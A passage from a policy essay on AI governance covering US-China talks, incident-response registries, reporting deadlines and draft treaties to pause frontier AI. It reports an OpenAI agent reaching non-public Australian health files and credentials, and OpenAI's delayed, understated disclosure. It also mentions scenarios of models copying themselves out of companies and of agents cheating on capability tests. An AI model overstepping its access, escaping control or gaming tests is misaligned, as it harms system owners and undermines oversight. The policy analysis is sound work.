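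Barrett objects that Chayes and Chayes looked at compliance without considering free riding, while Downs and his colleagues treated the two as one problem. Even when Barrett's model assumes, in line with Chayes and Chayes, that members always comply, only three states join. So Downs and his colleagues are right that cooperation can fail badly, but the difficulty is getting states to take part. Once a treaty can stop members from leaving, compliance follows almost automatically, because the worst a cheating member can do is behave as if it had left.

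This last step assumes that other states notice. A state has to announce that it is leaving a treaty, but it can hide cheating on a training limit, so an AI agreement would need good verification as well as a penalty for outsiders. Chayes and Chayes still have a point about smaller states, which may not know what is running in a foreign company's data centre on their own soil. The United States and China could not plausibly claim to lack capacity, but they could point to the ambiguity of a phrase such as "human control".

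### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva talks did not continue after the change of government in Washington.

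Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart talks on AI, but they had signed nothing (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). The two sides had different aims. Quartz (2026) reported that Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state groups, while China wanted technical rather than political discussions. The first meeting took place in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington.

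After that visit, each government published its own account. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints the passages together, and they are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence" for AI. Both governments committed to a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and to a communication channel for incidents. In its account, the US government promised the next exchange "by November", which The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) interprets as the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen.

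They met there on 19 November, and most of what they reportedly agreed about AI is not in writing.

| Subject | In writing | Only in officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue and incident channel | Both governments' September statements | – |
| Keeping AI under human control | China's November account, as something Xi urged both sides to do | – |
| Humans in military decisions | Nothing | Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed on it |
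| "Joint guardrails" | No details | Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set some |

Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the talks, has one sentence on AI and does not mention military use. The American broadcaster VOA confirmed that none of the written statements released after the talks included the military understanding.

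Bessent also described the understanding in two ways, saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" AI makes, and then that no "major military operation" should start without a human. A drone that picks its own target in the middle of a battle would break the first version but might well comply with the second. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* on 28 November that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

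The military understanding is unwritten and, in Crawford and Ostrom's grammar, at most a norm. The September commitments are firmer, but a government could keep them just by holding meetings and answering the phone, so Downs and his colleagues would expect high compliance.

Trump's public position is that America will accept no outside restraint. In Shenzhen he opposed "any form of globalist regulation", but also said of the technology that "we have to watch it". The promise of joint guardrails, which came a day later, is compatible with his position if he objects to rules made by many countries but not to a bargain with one. The administration's most recent step, on 3 December, concerned the accord with American companies rather than anything with Beijing.

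China is friendlier to international rules, at least officially. Xi asked in Shenzhen for coordination on safety, and in July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026) argues for practical cooperation alongside competition. But *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes how Beijing is also courting other countries with free, downloadable models. Bessent's stated aim is to keep dangerous models from non-state groups, and a rule that did this would have to restrict such releases once the models became capable enough. Neither government has offered to give up the part of its AI policy that the other most objects to.

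### The United Nations

The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025. The panel has 40 members and summarises evidence without recommending policies. It published its preliminary report in July 2026. The Dialogue brings governments together once a year, first in Geneva and then in New York in 2027. Both bodies deal only with non-military uses of AI, and neither can bind a state.

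The panel could still make an agreement easier. Cooperation in the threshold experiments depended on players knowing where the threshold was, and governments are more likely to accept an estimate of where AI becomes dangerous from a panel with both American and Chinese scientists than from a rival's laboratory. But the United States opposed the panel's appointment and would probably dispute any finding that supported restraint.

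The UN also gives a voice to countries that would suffer from an accident but have no frontier developer. They have little to offer in a bargain between the United States and China. A treaty could begin with those two countries and the main chip suppliers, and let other states join later on terms written into the original text. This would make it harder for the United States and China to turn the treaty into a club that protects their own companies.

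### Could any agreement hold?

Sceptics of any agreement argue that if the first country to build superintelligence gains lasting military and economic dominance, that gain would far outweigh any tariff or forfeited deposit. Each government would know that the other had a strong reason to cheat, and neither can yet verify that a determined cheat is keeping to a limit on training. The Soviet Union helped to write the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history.

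They add that a limit would bind the United States more tightly than China. An American lab that broke it would face journalists, whistleblowers and lawsuits, all of which the Chinese government can suppress. The United States would also be giving up its technological lead, which Bessent called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use.

Diplomacy is also slow, and a treaty that takes four years to negotiate would regulate systems nobody uses any more. Talks are fragile too; the Geneva channel lasted less than a year. A failed agreement could be worse than none, because the side that complied would have lost time it could not recover.

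Together, these arguments make a strong case against signing a cap on training now, but a weaker one against preparing a cap. They also apply to some agreements more than others.

The example of biological weapons is a better argument for verification than for giving up on agreements, because the 1972 convention had no inspections. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles had very intrusive inspections, and the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles under it in four years while they were still rivals. That treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of breaking it, but it had kept a class of weapons out of Europe for most of three decades. Missiles are easier to count than training runs, so the comparison shows only that states can reach an agreement despite distrust if inspectors can do their job.

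A government that believes superintelligence would bring dominance has a reason to race, but the value of winning also depends on whether it could control the system afterwards. If it thinks the chance of losing control is high, winning is worth much less, and a verified limit on both sides may be worth more. How officials in either government judge that chance is not public, and their judgment probably matters more than the wording of any agreement.

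There is some precedent for narrower agreements. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, point to the talks on safety at sea that the two countries' militaries have held since 1998. They argue that such talks last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides benefit. Even so, China cancelled a round in 2022 to protest against the U.S. House speaker's visit to Taiwan, and the talks resumed only in 2024. China Daily quotes a similar argument for limiting cooperation to shared risks, such as attacks by non-state groups, on the grounds that cooperation is "responsible self-protection" rather than a concession.

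Sceptics can fairly answer that these are the shallow agreements Downs and his colleagues described, which states keep because the agreements require little of them. A government that cited an incident channel as evidence that the race is under control would be misleading its public. But a shallow agreement can still produce what a deeper one would need, such as officials who know each other, shared definitions, and joint tests of monitoring devices. If a serious accident changed what both governments wanted, they could then negotiate a limit in months instead of years. The Vienna Convention made the Montreal Protocol easier to negotiate in much the same way.

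## Responding together when an incident happens

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each written down which test results would make them hold back a model. Mengesha argues that such policies focus on preventing harm and neglect how companies, governments and others would respond together if prevention failed. Each company sets its own triggers, separately for each type of hazard. He finds no triggers for cases that cross those boundaries, such as a cyberattack that disrupts safety procedures in biology labs, or a model that copies itself out of a company and then does nothing obviously dangerous. In a crisis like that, executives and officials would have to discuss for the first time who does what, without knowing how the others made decisions.

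Better prevention reduces the need for a joint response but doesn't remove it. If a company faces 100 separate hazards and stops each with 99% reliability, there is still a 63% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). A response plan, like other if-then commitments, also suits companies that disagree about how likely a disaster is.

### The Scenario Response Registry

Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry, which a public authority would maintain. It would work in four steps:

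1. An independent technical panel, whose members rotate, writes a library of scenarios and the harm each might cause.
2. AI labs, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies file "if-then" plans. Each plan gives the threshold for acting, the actions, and the resources set aside for them, in a standard format and with a time stamp.
3. The registry compares the plans, looks for gaps and overlaps, and suggests improvements.
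4. The panel updates the scenarios after drills and real incidents.

The scenarios could be public, while only the authority and the organisations concerned would see the plans. Organisations could also have to post a bond, which they would forfeit if they failed to act when their own trigger was met. The quality of a company's plan would affect how closely auditors examined it and how much capital it had to hold.

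The third step is the most useful. Suppose an AI agent is attacking other systems from rented chips. The lab plans to ask its cloud provider to cut the agent off within an hour. The provider plans to suspend a customer only on a regulator's order, and the regulator has nobody on duty at weekends. Each plan might look sensible by itself, but if the attack began on a Saturday, the provider would not cut the agent off before Monday.

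### Would companies file honest plans?

A bond makes a company's response plan more credible because the company loses money if it breaks the plan, but it also gives the company a reason to be vague. A promise to switch off a model within six hours is much easier to break than a promise to "convene senior leadership". The rewards for writing a detailed plan would have to outweigh the added risk of losing the bond.

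The bond would also have to be large. Suppose keeping the promise costs a lab $200 million, and the registry has a 50% chance of proving that the lab's trigger was met. The lab saves money by breaking the promise unless the bond is more than $400 million. Most of the evidence would be inside the lab, and the bond would give the lab a reason not to look for it. Triggers that outsiders can see, such as a complaint from the owner of a hacked system, would reduce this problem.

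Company lawyers would make the plans even vaguer, since a plan that a lab filed and then ignored could be used against it in court. Competition law is another difficulty, because rivals should not exchange information such as plans to delay a release. The authority could keep such details confidential and tell each organisation only what it needs to know.

Mengesha acknowledges that organisations may file plans they cannot or will not carry out, that filing could create false confidence, and that companies or officials might steer the choice of scenarios to suit themselves. He answers that it is better to have an imperfect arrangement now than to wait for a perfect one. This argument is more convincing for the drills than for the filed plans, because a drill can reveal that nobody answers the emergency number even if everyone who filed a plan was optimistic or evasive.

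Mengesha does not name an agency to run the registry. A regulator that can fine companies has the power to collect a bond, but companies would tell it as little as possible. American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since 1976 by having pilots report mistakes to NASA, which removes their names. The aviation regulator usually waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. A national AI safety institute could likewise hold the plans and run the drills, while a separate regulator decided whether a company had forfeited its bond. Mengesha thinks single countries, pairs of countries or groups of labs could start their own registries, as long as their procedures were compatible.

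### What other emergencies have taught

Mengesha takes three models from other fields. The first, the International Health Regulations, settles when a country must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) about a health threat. A government has 48 hours to assess an urgent event. It then has 24 hours to notify the WHO if the answer to at least two of four questions is yes:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
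- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

Officials can often answer these questions before they know what the disease is. Every country must also have an office that the WHO can reach at any hour.

The duty to notify failed at the start of the Covid pandemic. The WHO learned of the unexplained pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 from the city health commission's website and an online report, rather than from a notification by China. It asked China for information on 1 January and got a reply on 3 January, although the International Health Regulations require a first reply within 24 hours. The regulations also let the WHO follow up on unofficial reports, so it could ask without waiting for a notification. AI regulators need the same freedom,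 because a victim may notice an attack before the developer does, as Hugging Face did.

Countries that promptly report health threats can suffer for it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days many governments had banned flights from southern Africa. An AI lab that expects its first report of an incident to bring a lawsuit or a suspension has a similar reason to delay reporting.

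The International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale gives governments a common way to describe how severe an event is. It runs from 0 to 7, and each level is roughly ten times as severe as the one below. The scale also covers events that hurt nobody, because officials consider how many layers of protection failed. Officials rated a 1989 fire at Spain's Vandellós nuclear plant level 3, although it released no radiation. AI reporting rules mostly lack an equivalent. The World Internet Conference defines an AI incident as an event that causes consequences such as injury, disruption to critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. An agent that broke into a power station's controls and left without changing anything might not meet that definition.

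At Fukushima in 2011, the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale did not give governments a shared view of the danger. Japan's regulator rated the accident 4 on 12 March and 5 on 18 March, then raised it to 7, the maximum, on 12 April. In the first week, Japan evacuated people within 20 kilometres of the plant, while the United States advised its citizens to stay 80 kilometres away. The regulator had poor information, and the scale leaves the rating to the country where the accident happened. AI labs that rated their own incidents would have better information than the regulator did, but they would also have more reason to understate the severity early on.

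The United States also assigns one or more lead agencies in advance to each of its 16 critical infrastructure sectors, which include energy, water and health care. These agencies bring companies together and share warnings with them. In May 2021 a ransomware attack led Colonial Pipeline to shut down a pipeline that carried almost half of the East Coast's fuel. The Transportation Security Administration was responsible for pipeline security, but the White House put the Energy Department in charge of the response. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, heard about the attack from the FBI. CISA's acting director told senators he did not think the company would have contacted the agency on its own.

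Sector leads are harder to choose for general-purpose AI, because the same model can cause incidents in a hospital, a bank and a power grid on the same day. A government needs one office that receives every AI incident report and passes it to the agency for the affected sector.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

An OpenAI agent researching medical spending reached non-public files on an Australian government health statistics portal on 18 June 2026 (19 June in Australia). OpenAI found the incident during a review of its past training and testing, which it began after the attack on Hugging Face. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs much of what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November.

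| Date (2026) | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent reaches the files | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal | 84 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 85 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, alerts Australia's cyber intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 89 |
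| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of the incident | 93 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | 98 |

OpenAI did not know about the incident for the first 55 days, so a reporting deadline could not have helped until the company looked for incidents. It then took another 29 days to write to the agency, a delay it attributed to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*. Its review covered 50 petabytes of data, but its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, later accepted that it should have been much faster.

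Even with the extra month, OpenAI's first report was unreliable. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials. By the end of September, it listed credentials among the things the model had accessed, according to News' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026). It had also identified activity involving three other Australian health and crime-statistics bodies. A short, provisional warning in August would have let Services Australia close the portal almost a month earlier, and OpenAI could have corrected the details later.

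Part of the delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI had written to a mailbox for public tips, which staff checked only "once a day" and which attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The agency first rated the incident as low impact. On 19 September a ministerial aide asked the agency whether it had involved the AI Safety Institute, and its security chief said it had not. A registry of response plans might have helped. An exercise based on a developer reporting a break-in would have made the agency choose a contact and decide when to call the institute.

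The Australian assistant minister Andrew Charlton said that reports must be timely, complete and sent to the right address, and that OpenAI's did not meet those requirements. According to The Insider's *Австралия ужесточает контроль над ИИ после взлома госпортала агентом OpenAI*, which cites the Australian broadcaster ABC, the government planned to introduce a bill on AI safety standards by the end of 2026 and pass it early in 2027. It also set up a taskforce to look for gaps in the law, including in reporting. Government sources initially thought OpenAI was unlikely to have broken any Australian law.

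### When would the clock have started?

The table shows when the main American and European deadlines would fall if OpenAI first learned of the incident on 12 August and New York's RAISE Act were already in force.

| Rule | When the clock starts | Latest date for a report | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | 27 August (15 days) | The state's Office of Emergency Services |
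| New York RAISE Act | The developer learns of a critical safety incident | 15 August (72 hours) | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| EU code of practice | The company becomes aware that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August (5 days) | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

Each deadline would have fallen at least two weeks before OpenAI's email, but probably none of the three rules covered the incident. Nobody had died or been injured. The states' rules have only one category that doesn't require actual harm, which is deceiving the developer, and getting around a foreign website's restrictions does not clearly fit it. The EU code has a category that fits better, but OpenAI could argue that an internal model that entered an Australian portal had not affected the EU market.

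Even if all three rules had applied, none would have required OpenAI to tell Australia. California's emergency office can pass reports to the federal government and other state agencies, but the law doesn't require it to contact foreign authorities. SB 53 does require a developer to warn an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unauthorised access to health statistics posed no such risk. The rules are meant to inform regulators, so a law meant to help victims has to require a separate notice to the owner of the affected system.

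A deadline that starts with "discovery" also leaves room to dispute when discovery happened. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI backs Singapore’s call for AI incident transparency*, Lehane promised that OpenAI would alert those affected as soon as it was "confident" that it had identified an incident, but gave no deadline. A company that investigates slowly can keep such a promise and still report late. The EU code partly addresses this by covering cases in which a company suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that its model was involved. Lehane said that some countries want a deep analysis first, while others want to know at once. A drafter can satisfy both by requiring a brief first notice after a few days and a full report some weeks later, as the EU code does.

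OpenAI's voluntary rules have a similar gap. On 16 September it published a framework for disclosing unintended behaviour by its models. It aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, including those that may require notifying an outside party, have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Cases with an outside victim, where a deadline would be most useful, are therefore the least likely to have one. The six reports that OpenAI published that day did not appear to include the Australian case, although the company had emailed the agency six days earlier.

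Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI have, like OpenAI, reported similar incidents months after they happened, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. A shared deadline would also reduce the competitive disadvantage of reporting quickly, since a company that does so attracts bad publicity while its slower rivals look safer.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

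Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, wrote that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way. The incident channel the two governments announced in September could help, but much of it remains undefined. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

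The White House's September fact sheet does not define "incident", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The investor Stephen Wu asked whether the term would include a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. In talks before the summit, the United States had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. But a government would judge the threat by what it knew, and it might see none in an experimental agent that had accidentally entered a foreign database, even if the database's owner might see espionage.

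A better test is whether the other government could mistake the event for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union used this kind of definition in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. Because the agreement covered unexplained incidents, neither side could wait to give notice until it knew the cause.

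Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led the talks on the AI safety channel between the US and China. The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). An attack by AI agents could plausibly be reported on either line, so the governments need to say which one to use or require each office to alert the other. Whoever answers must also be able to reach the country's AI labs and its leaders at night. Otherwise a message can be delayed, as in the Australian case, where one took nine days to get from a mailbox to the prime minister's office.

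A hotline agreement also needs to oblige each government to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart, and China refused. A government that is angry or still deciding what to say has reasons not to answer, so the agreement could require at least an acknowledgement within an hour.

The warning channel between the US and China depends on domestic reporting duties in both countries, because neither government can warn the other about an incident it hasn't heard about. If a US lab takes 29 days to report an incident and the government then has 24 hours to pass the report on, China may not hear for 30 days. OpenAI says it is working on ways to report safety and security incidents to the US government, but a voluntary procedure would let each company decide when to report. Reporting deadlines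 should be in hours while an agent is still active, because the other government may be deciding how to retaliate.

If a government says its AI agent attacked another country's systems by accident, the claim alone is weak evidence, because a government that had attacked deliberately would say the same. The claim becomes more credible if the government also shares something that would ruin a deliberate attack, such as information that lets the other side find the agent and shut it out. Security officials may resist sharing this because it could expose weaknesses in their own systems or reveal how they spotted the problem. The two governments would have to agree in advance on a minimum that each will always share, perhaps which of the other's systems is affected, whether the agent is still active and how to block it.

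They also need a rule about publicity. In the Australian case, the agency's security chief wanted OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Governments may need a few days of secrecy to repair a system, but unlimited secrecy would let both hide embarrassing failures from other potential victims. Each side would also want the other to promise not to treat a warning as a confession or use it to justify new export controls. Without that promise, a government may say nothing and hope nobody traces the agent.

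## One call written out as a working agreement

*Pacing the Frontier* asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. An agreement could split this into a duty to build the tools, which starts at once, and a limit on AI development, which takes effect only if triggered. The limit goes beyond the letter's text, but the tools would be of little help in an emergency if nobody had agreed how to use them. Some of the names and numbers below come from Fist and colleagues, who wrote 23 recommendations in response to the letter. The rest are guesses that show how the parts could fit together.

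### Filling in the six components

Companies could take on the duty through a contract among themselves, or governments could take it on and bind the companies by law. This example uses governments because a law applies even to a company that refuses to sign anything, and it avoids most of the antitrust problem. The law would cover every developer that uses more than 10,000 H100-equivalents (each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip), whether it owns or rents the chips, and wherever they are. Rented chips matter because, as Fist and colleagues report, the White House says that China's Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K3 model on advanced Nvidia chips in Thailand, which it used through a cloud service. The example has no revenue test, so well-funded start-ups without sales would also have to comply.

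The limit could apply only to research that AI agents do on their own, or to all the chips a developer uses for training and experiments. An agents-only limit is closer to the wording of the call, but a company could escape it by having an employee approve each experiment. The example therefore limits each developer to 50,000 H100-equivalents for all training and experiments. This would still constrain AI agents, because they can devise experiments on any chip but would need chips under the limit to run them. Inspectors are also better at recognising training than at distinguishing AI research from ordinary use of a model. Developers could use their other chips to serve customers or test existing models. The limit would also slow human-led research and safety research that involves training. Outsiders don't know how many chips companies now use for experiments, so the governments should revisit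 the figure once they have seen two quarterly chip registers.

In this example, the trigger is a test of what the agents can do, because outside estimates of how much research has sped up, like METR's for Anthropic, are too imprecise to enforce. Twice a year, evaluators give each developer's best agents 20 unpublished research projects, each of which took a skilled team about a month. If any one developer's agents finish more than five without help, honestly or by cheating, the limit starts for every covered developer in both countries. It also starts if a developer refuses the test.

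The limit could then last until a panel declares the research safe, or lapse on a fixed date unless both governments renew it. A limit without an end date protects better against an irreversible accident. But thezvi quotes one OpenAI employee who signed the letter and promised to resist "endless unachievable gates". Either government could also abandon an open-ended limit. The limit in this example lapses after 180 days.

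The example's checks start with chip registers, inspections and interviews with randomly chosen staff rather than waiting for secure chips, because Fist and colleagues say that no verification technology is mature and that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide are working on it. Meanwhile, government and industry would develop the technology through a joint AI Verification Consortium, which Fist and colleagues propose. In one of its competitions, teams with real computing clusters would sign mock agreements and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that another team had cheated.

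A company that breaks the limit could face a fine or an order to switch off the excess chips. The example uses an order because a company may be willing to pay a fine to stay ahead. A company that disobeys the order is fined weekly. If a government fails to enforce the limit on its own companies, the other government may suspend the limit too. Trade penalties would be an alternative, but suspension needs no court and no help from other countries.

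The agreement could be open to every state from the start or begin with the United States and China. When OpenAI's Dean Ball signed the letter, he wrote that those two seemed to be enough to start. Starting with two also means fewer vetoes. Either country could leave with 12 months' notice, which is longer than the roughly eight-month lead that Fist and colleagues think American models have over Chinese ones. Registers and inspections would continue during the notice period.

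In the example, a developer must send a short warning after an incident, then a full report when it has finished investigating. The warning is due within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the agent is still active, and goes to both the government and the owner of the affected system. The 72-hour deadline is the same as in the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill from July 2026. Governments would also hold drills. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) suggests measuring how long regulators take to halt a training run or withdraw a model.

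The table is an illustration only. No government or company has proposed these terms.

| Component | Terms | Who acts | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the duty | Developers using more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, owned or rented, in any country | The US Commerce Department; an agency that China names | China names its agency by 31 March 2027 |
| Act, trigger and end | At most 50,000 H100-equivalents per developer for training and experiments. Starts if agents finish more than 5 of 20 month-long projects, or a developer refuses the test. Lapses after 180 days unless both governments renew it | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its Chinese counterpart run the tests | First tests by 31 January 2028, then every six months |
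| Check | Chip registers every 90 days; up to 10 inspections a year in each country at 24 hours' notice, without a veto; random staff interviews | The US Bureau of Industry and Security and its Chinese counterpart keep the registers; each government inspects the other's sites | First registers by 29 October 2027; a pilot data centre with full verification by 31 December 2028 |
| Consequence | Five days' warning, then an order to switch off the excess chips, then a fine of 1% of yearly revenue per week. If a breach continues for 30 days, the other government may suspend the limit | The Commerce Department and its Chinese counterpart | From the day the agreement takes effect |
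| Participation | Takes effect when both countries have passed the necessary laws. Others may join on the same terms. 12 months' notice to leave | The US and Chinese governments | 1 July 2027 |
| Incident | Warning within 24 or 72 hours, full report within 30 days. Governments warn each other within 24 hours and acknowledge within one | Developers; CAISI and its Chinese counterpart | First shutdown drill by 31 December 2027 |

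Congress would also give CAISI at least $84 million a year, the minimum Fist and colleagues recommend. Unlike the letter, this version makes failure easy to see, because anyone could check whether CAISI had its budget and whether the pilot data centre had opened. The date of 1 July 2027 is optimistic, given that by November 2026 Congress had not even made outside audits compulsory.

### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

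The most fully drafted proposal, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is much stricter. It contains a 15-article draft treaty with commentary. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented a shorter version at the IASEAI conference in 2026. They want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt that could last for decades, and they describe the agreement's numbers as best guesses.

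| Subject | Terms in the draft |
|---|---|
| Training cap | No training run above 10²⁴ operations, and no further training of existing models above 10²³ |
| Monitored range | Between 10²² and 10²⁴, US and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run in writing, and it may use only listed methods |
| Chips | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents goes into a declared facility within 120 days; states update their registers every 90 days |
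| Research | Bans or controls on work towards better general training methods, training outside monitored facilities and better AI chips |
| Governing body | A council of the United States and China, each with a veto; the head of a technical body can change thresholds for 30 days in an emergency |
| Verification | Continuous monitoring of declared sites, with inspectors, cameras, power readings and repeated calculations among the possible methods; up to 20 inspections of suspected sites a year in each country |
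| Violations | The accused state replies within 36 hours and explains within five days; sanctions may follow, with sabotage or military strikes as a last resort |
| Exit | 12 months' notice; the departing state gives up or disables its AI clusters and chip-making equipment |

The training cap is a tenth of the EU's threshold, and the authors count between 50 and 100 models that had already passed it by mid-2025. The chip limit fits the training limits. A hidden cluster of sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need roughly a week to reach the monitored range at 10²² operations and two years to reach the cap at 10²⁴.

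That holds only while training methods stay the same. Scher and colleagues assume that, without restrictions on research, the computing power needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. After a little over four years, the same 16 chips could train in a week a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ operations today. A single invention can also speed up the fall. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power needed by a factor of 7.2. A halt meant to last decades therefore has to restrict research as well as chips.

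The draft's inspection rule has a serious flaw, because inspecting a suspected site requires the council's consensus and the United States or China could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which the draft models these inspections, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it, and the accused state has no vote. The draft would also require a council member's consent to a finding that it broke the agreement. The other country could still impose sanctions by itself, but it would have to decide whether to attack a data centre without having been able to inspect it. The example avoids this by letting each government inspect without the other's consent.

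The exit terms are also implausible. A superpower that had decided to leave would be unlikely to hand over its chips first, and the draft relies on the threat of sabotage or strikes to make it comply.

### What a halt would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would mean giving up useful AI capabilities and the American lead. They also accept that inspections could expose secrets, that industry and financial markets would lose money, and that governments could misuse some of the new powers. Existing models could stay in use, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars.

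Their main answer is that racing is worse. They argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would be unacceptable, since governments take strict precautions against far smaller risks in fields like nuclear power. This argument is persuasive if the chance is close to 10% and a halt would remove most of that risk. Someone who puts the chance at one in 10,000 would worry much more that a halt would delay new medicines by decades.

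Scher and colleagues argue that governments should not wait until the danger is clearer, because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and chips and secret data centres will spread in the meantime. They also want to stop before AI can do much of the research on AI, because after that point inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. In August 2025 they thought existing models did not obviously have this ability. Anthropic's estimate of how much of its research Claude led a year later suggests that the draft may already need stronger controls on existing models. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult those controls would be.

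Another objection is that societies usually adapt to dangerous technology by building defences. Scher and colleagues doubt that defences will always arrive in time, and give biological weapons as a possible case where they won't. Fist and colleagues agree that biological attacks are easier to scale up than defences, but they recommend investing in defences anyway, because a more resilient society could let AI development go further before it had to slow down. Their recommendation suits the example better than the draft, since a 180-day limit is useful mainly for what people do with the time.

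The restrictions on research would also face legal challenges. American law has treated information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment it is created, even by a private citizen, but the commentary on the draft acknowledges that nobody has settled whether this is constitutional. Restricting AI research would affect far more people. The commentary estimates that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers and that the top conferences attract about 70,000 people.

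### One laboratory for the whole world

A different design would replace coordination among rivals with a single project. Miotti and Wasil proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, before the first AI safety summit in 2023. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual work. MAGIC would be the only organisation in the world allowed to develop AGI, and scientists from all member countries would work there in a closed, heavily guarded facility. Nobody else could use more than 10²⁴ operations to train a model. Below that cap, developers of potentially dangerous systems would have to show that those systems were safe. MAGIC would also maintain a "kill switch" to halt development or withdraw a model in an emergency.

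This would remove the race between companies, which should reduce the risk if Armstrong and colleagues' model is right. But governments would still have to agree on who runs it. Each would also know that the others could learn from the shared research, then leave and build their own version.

The strongest objection is that MAGIC concentrates power. Whoever controlled the laboratory would control the only advanced AI in the world, and no rival laboratory could expose its mistakes or resist its orders. Its secrecy would also keep out journalists and most outside researchers. Miotti and Wasil promise democratic oversight, but citizens of the member countries would not vote in a common election, and some member governments might not hold free elections.

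Agreements among rivals concentrate power too, though less. The treaty draft would gather chips into monitored sites, track researchers and give two governments a veto over everything. thezvi notes that many people denounce any groundwork for such a deal as "international tyranny". Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could give perhaps one to ten people unrivalled power. That answer assumes somebody could control a superintelligence, which they doubt. If nobody could, the better argument for their agreement is that it might keep people alive.

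The main danger in the example is that officials would use chip registers and shutdown orders against a company they disliked. The US Defense Department's treatment of Anthropic in early 2026 makes this a realistic worry. Published reasons, appeals to a court and a limit that expires would all help guard against it. Companies might also try to shape the rules in their own favor. Axios reported that Sam Altman told reporters OpenAI had helped word the letter. The companies will probably want a say in the numbers as well. The example gives every developer the same limit of 50,000 H100-equivalents, which restrains the largest companies most. A limit based on each company's current use would protect the leaders' advantage.

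### If a leading company refuses

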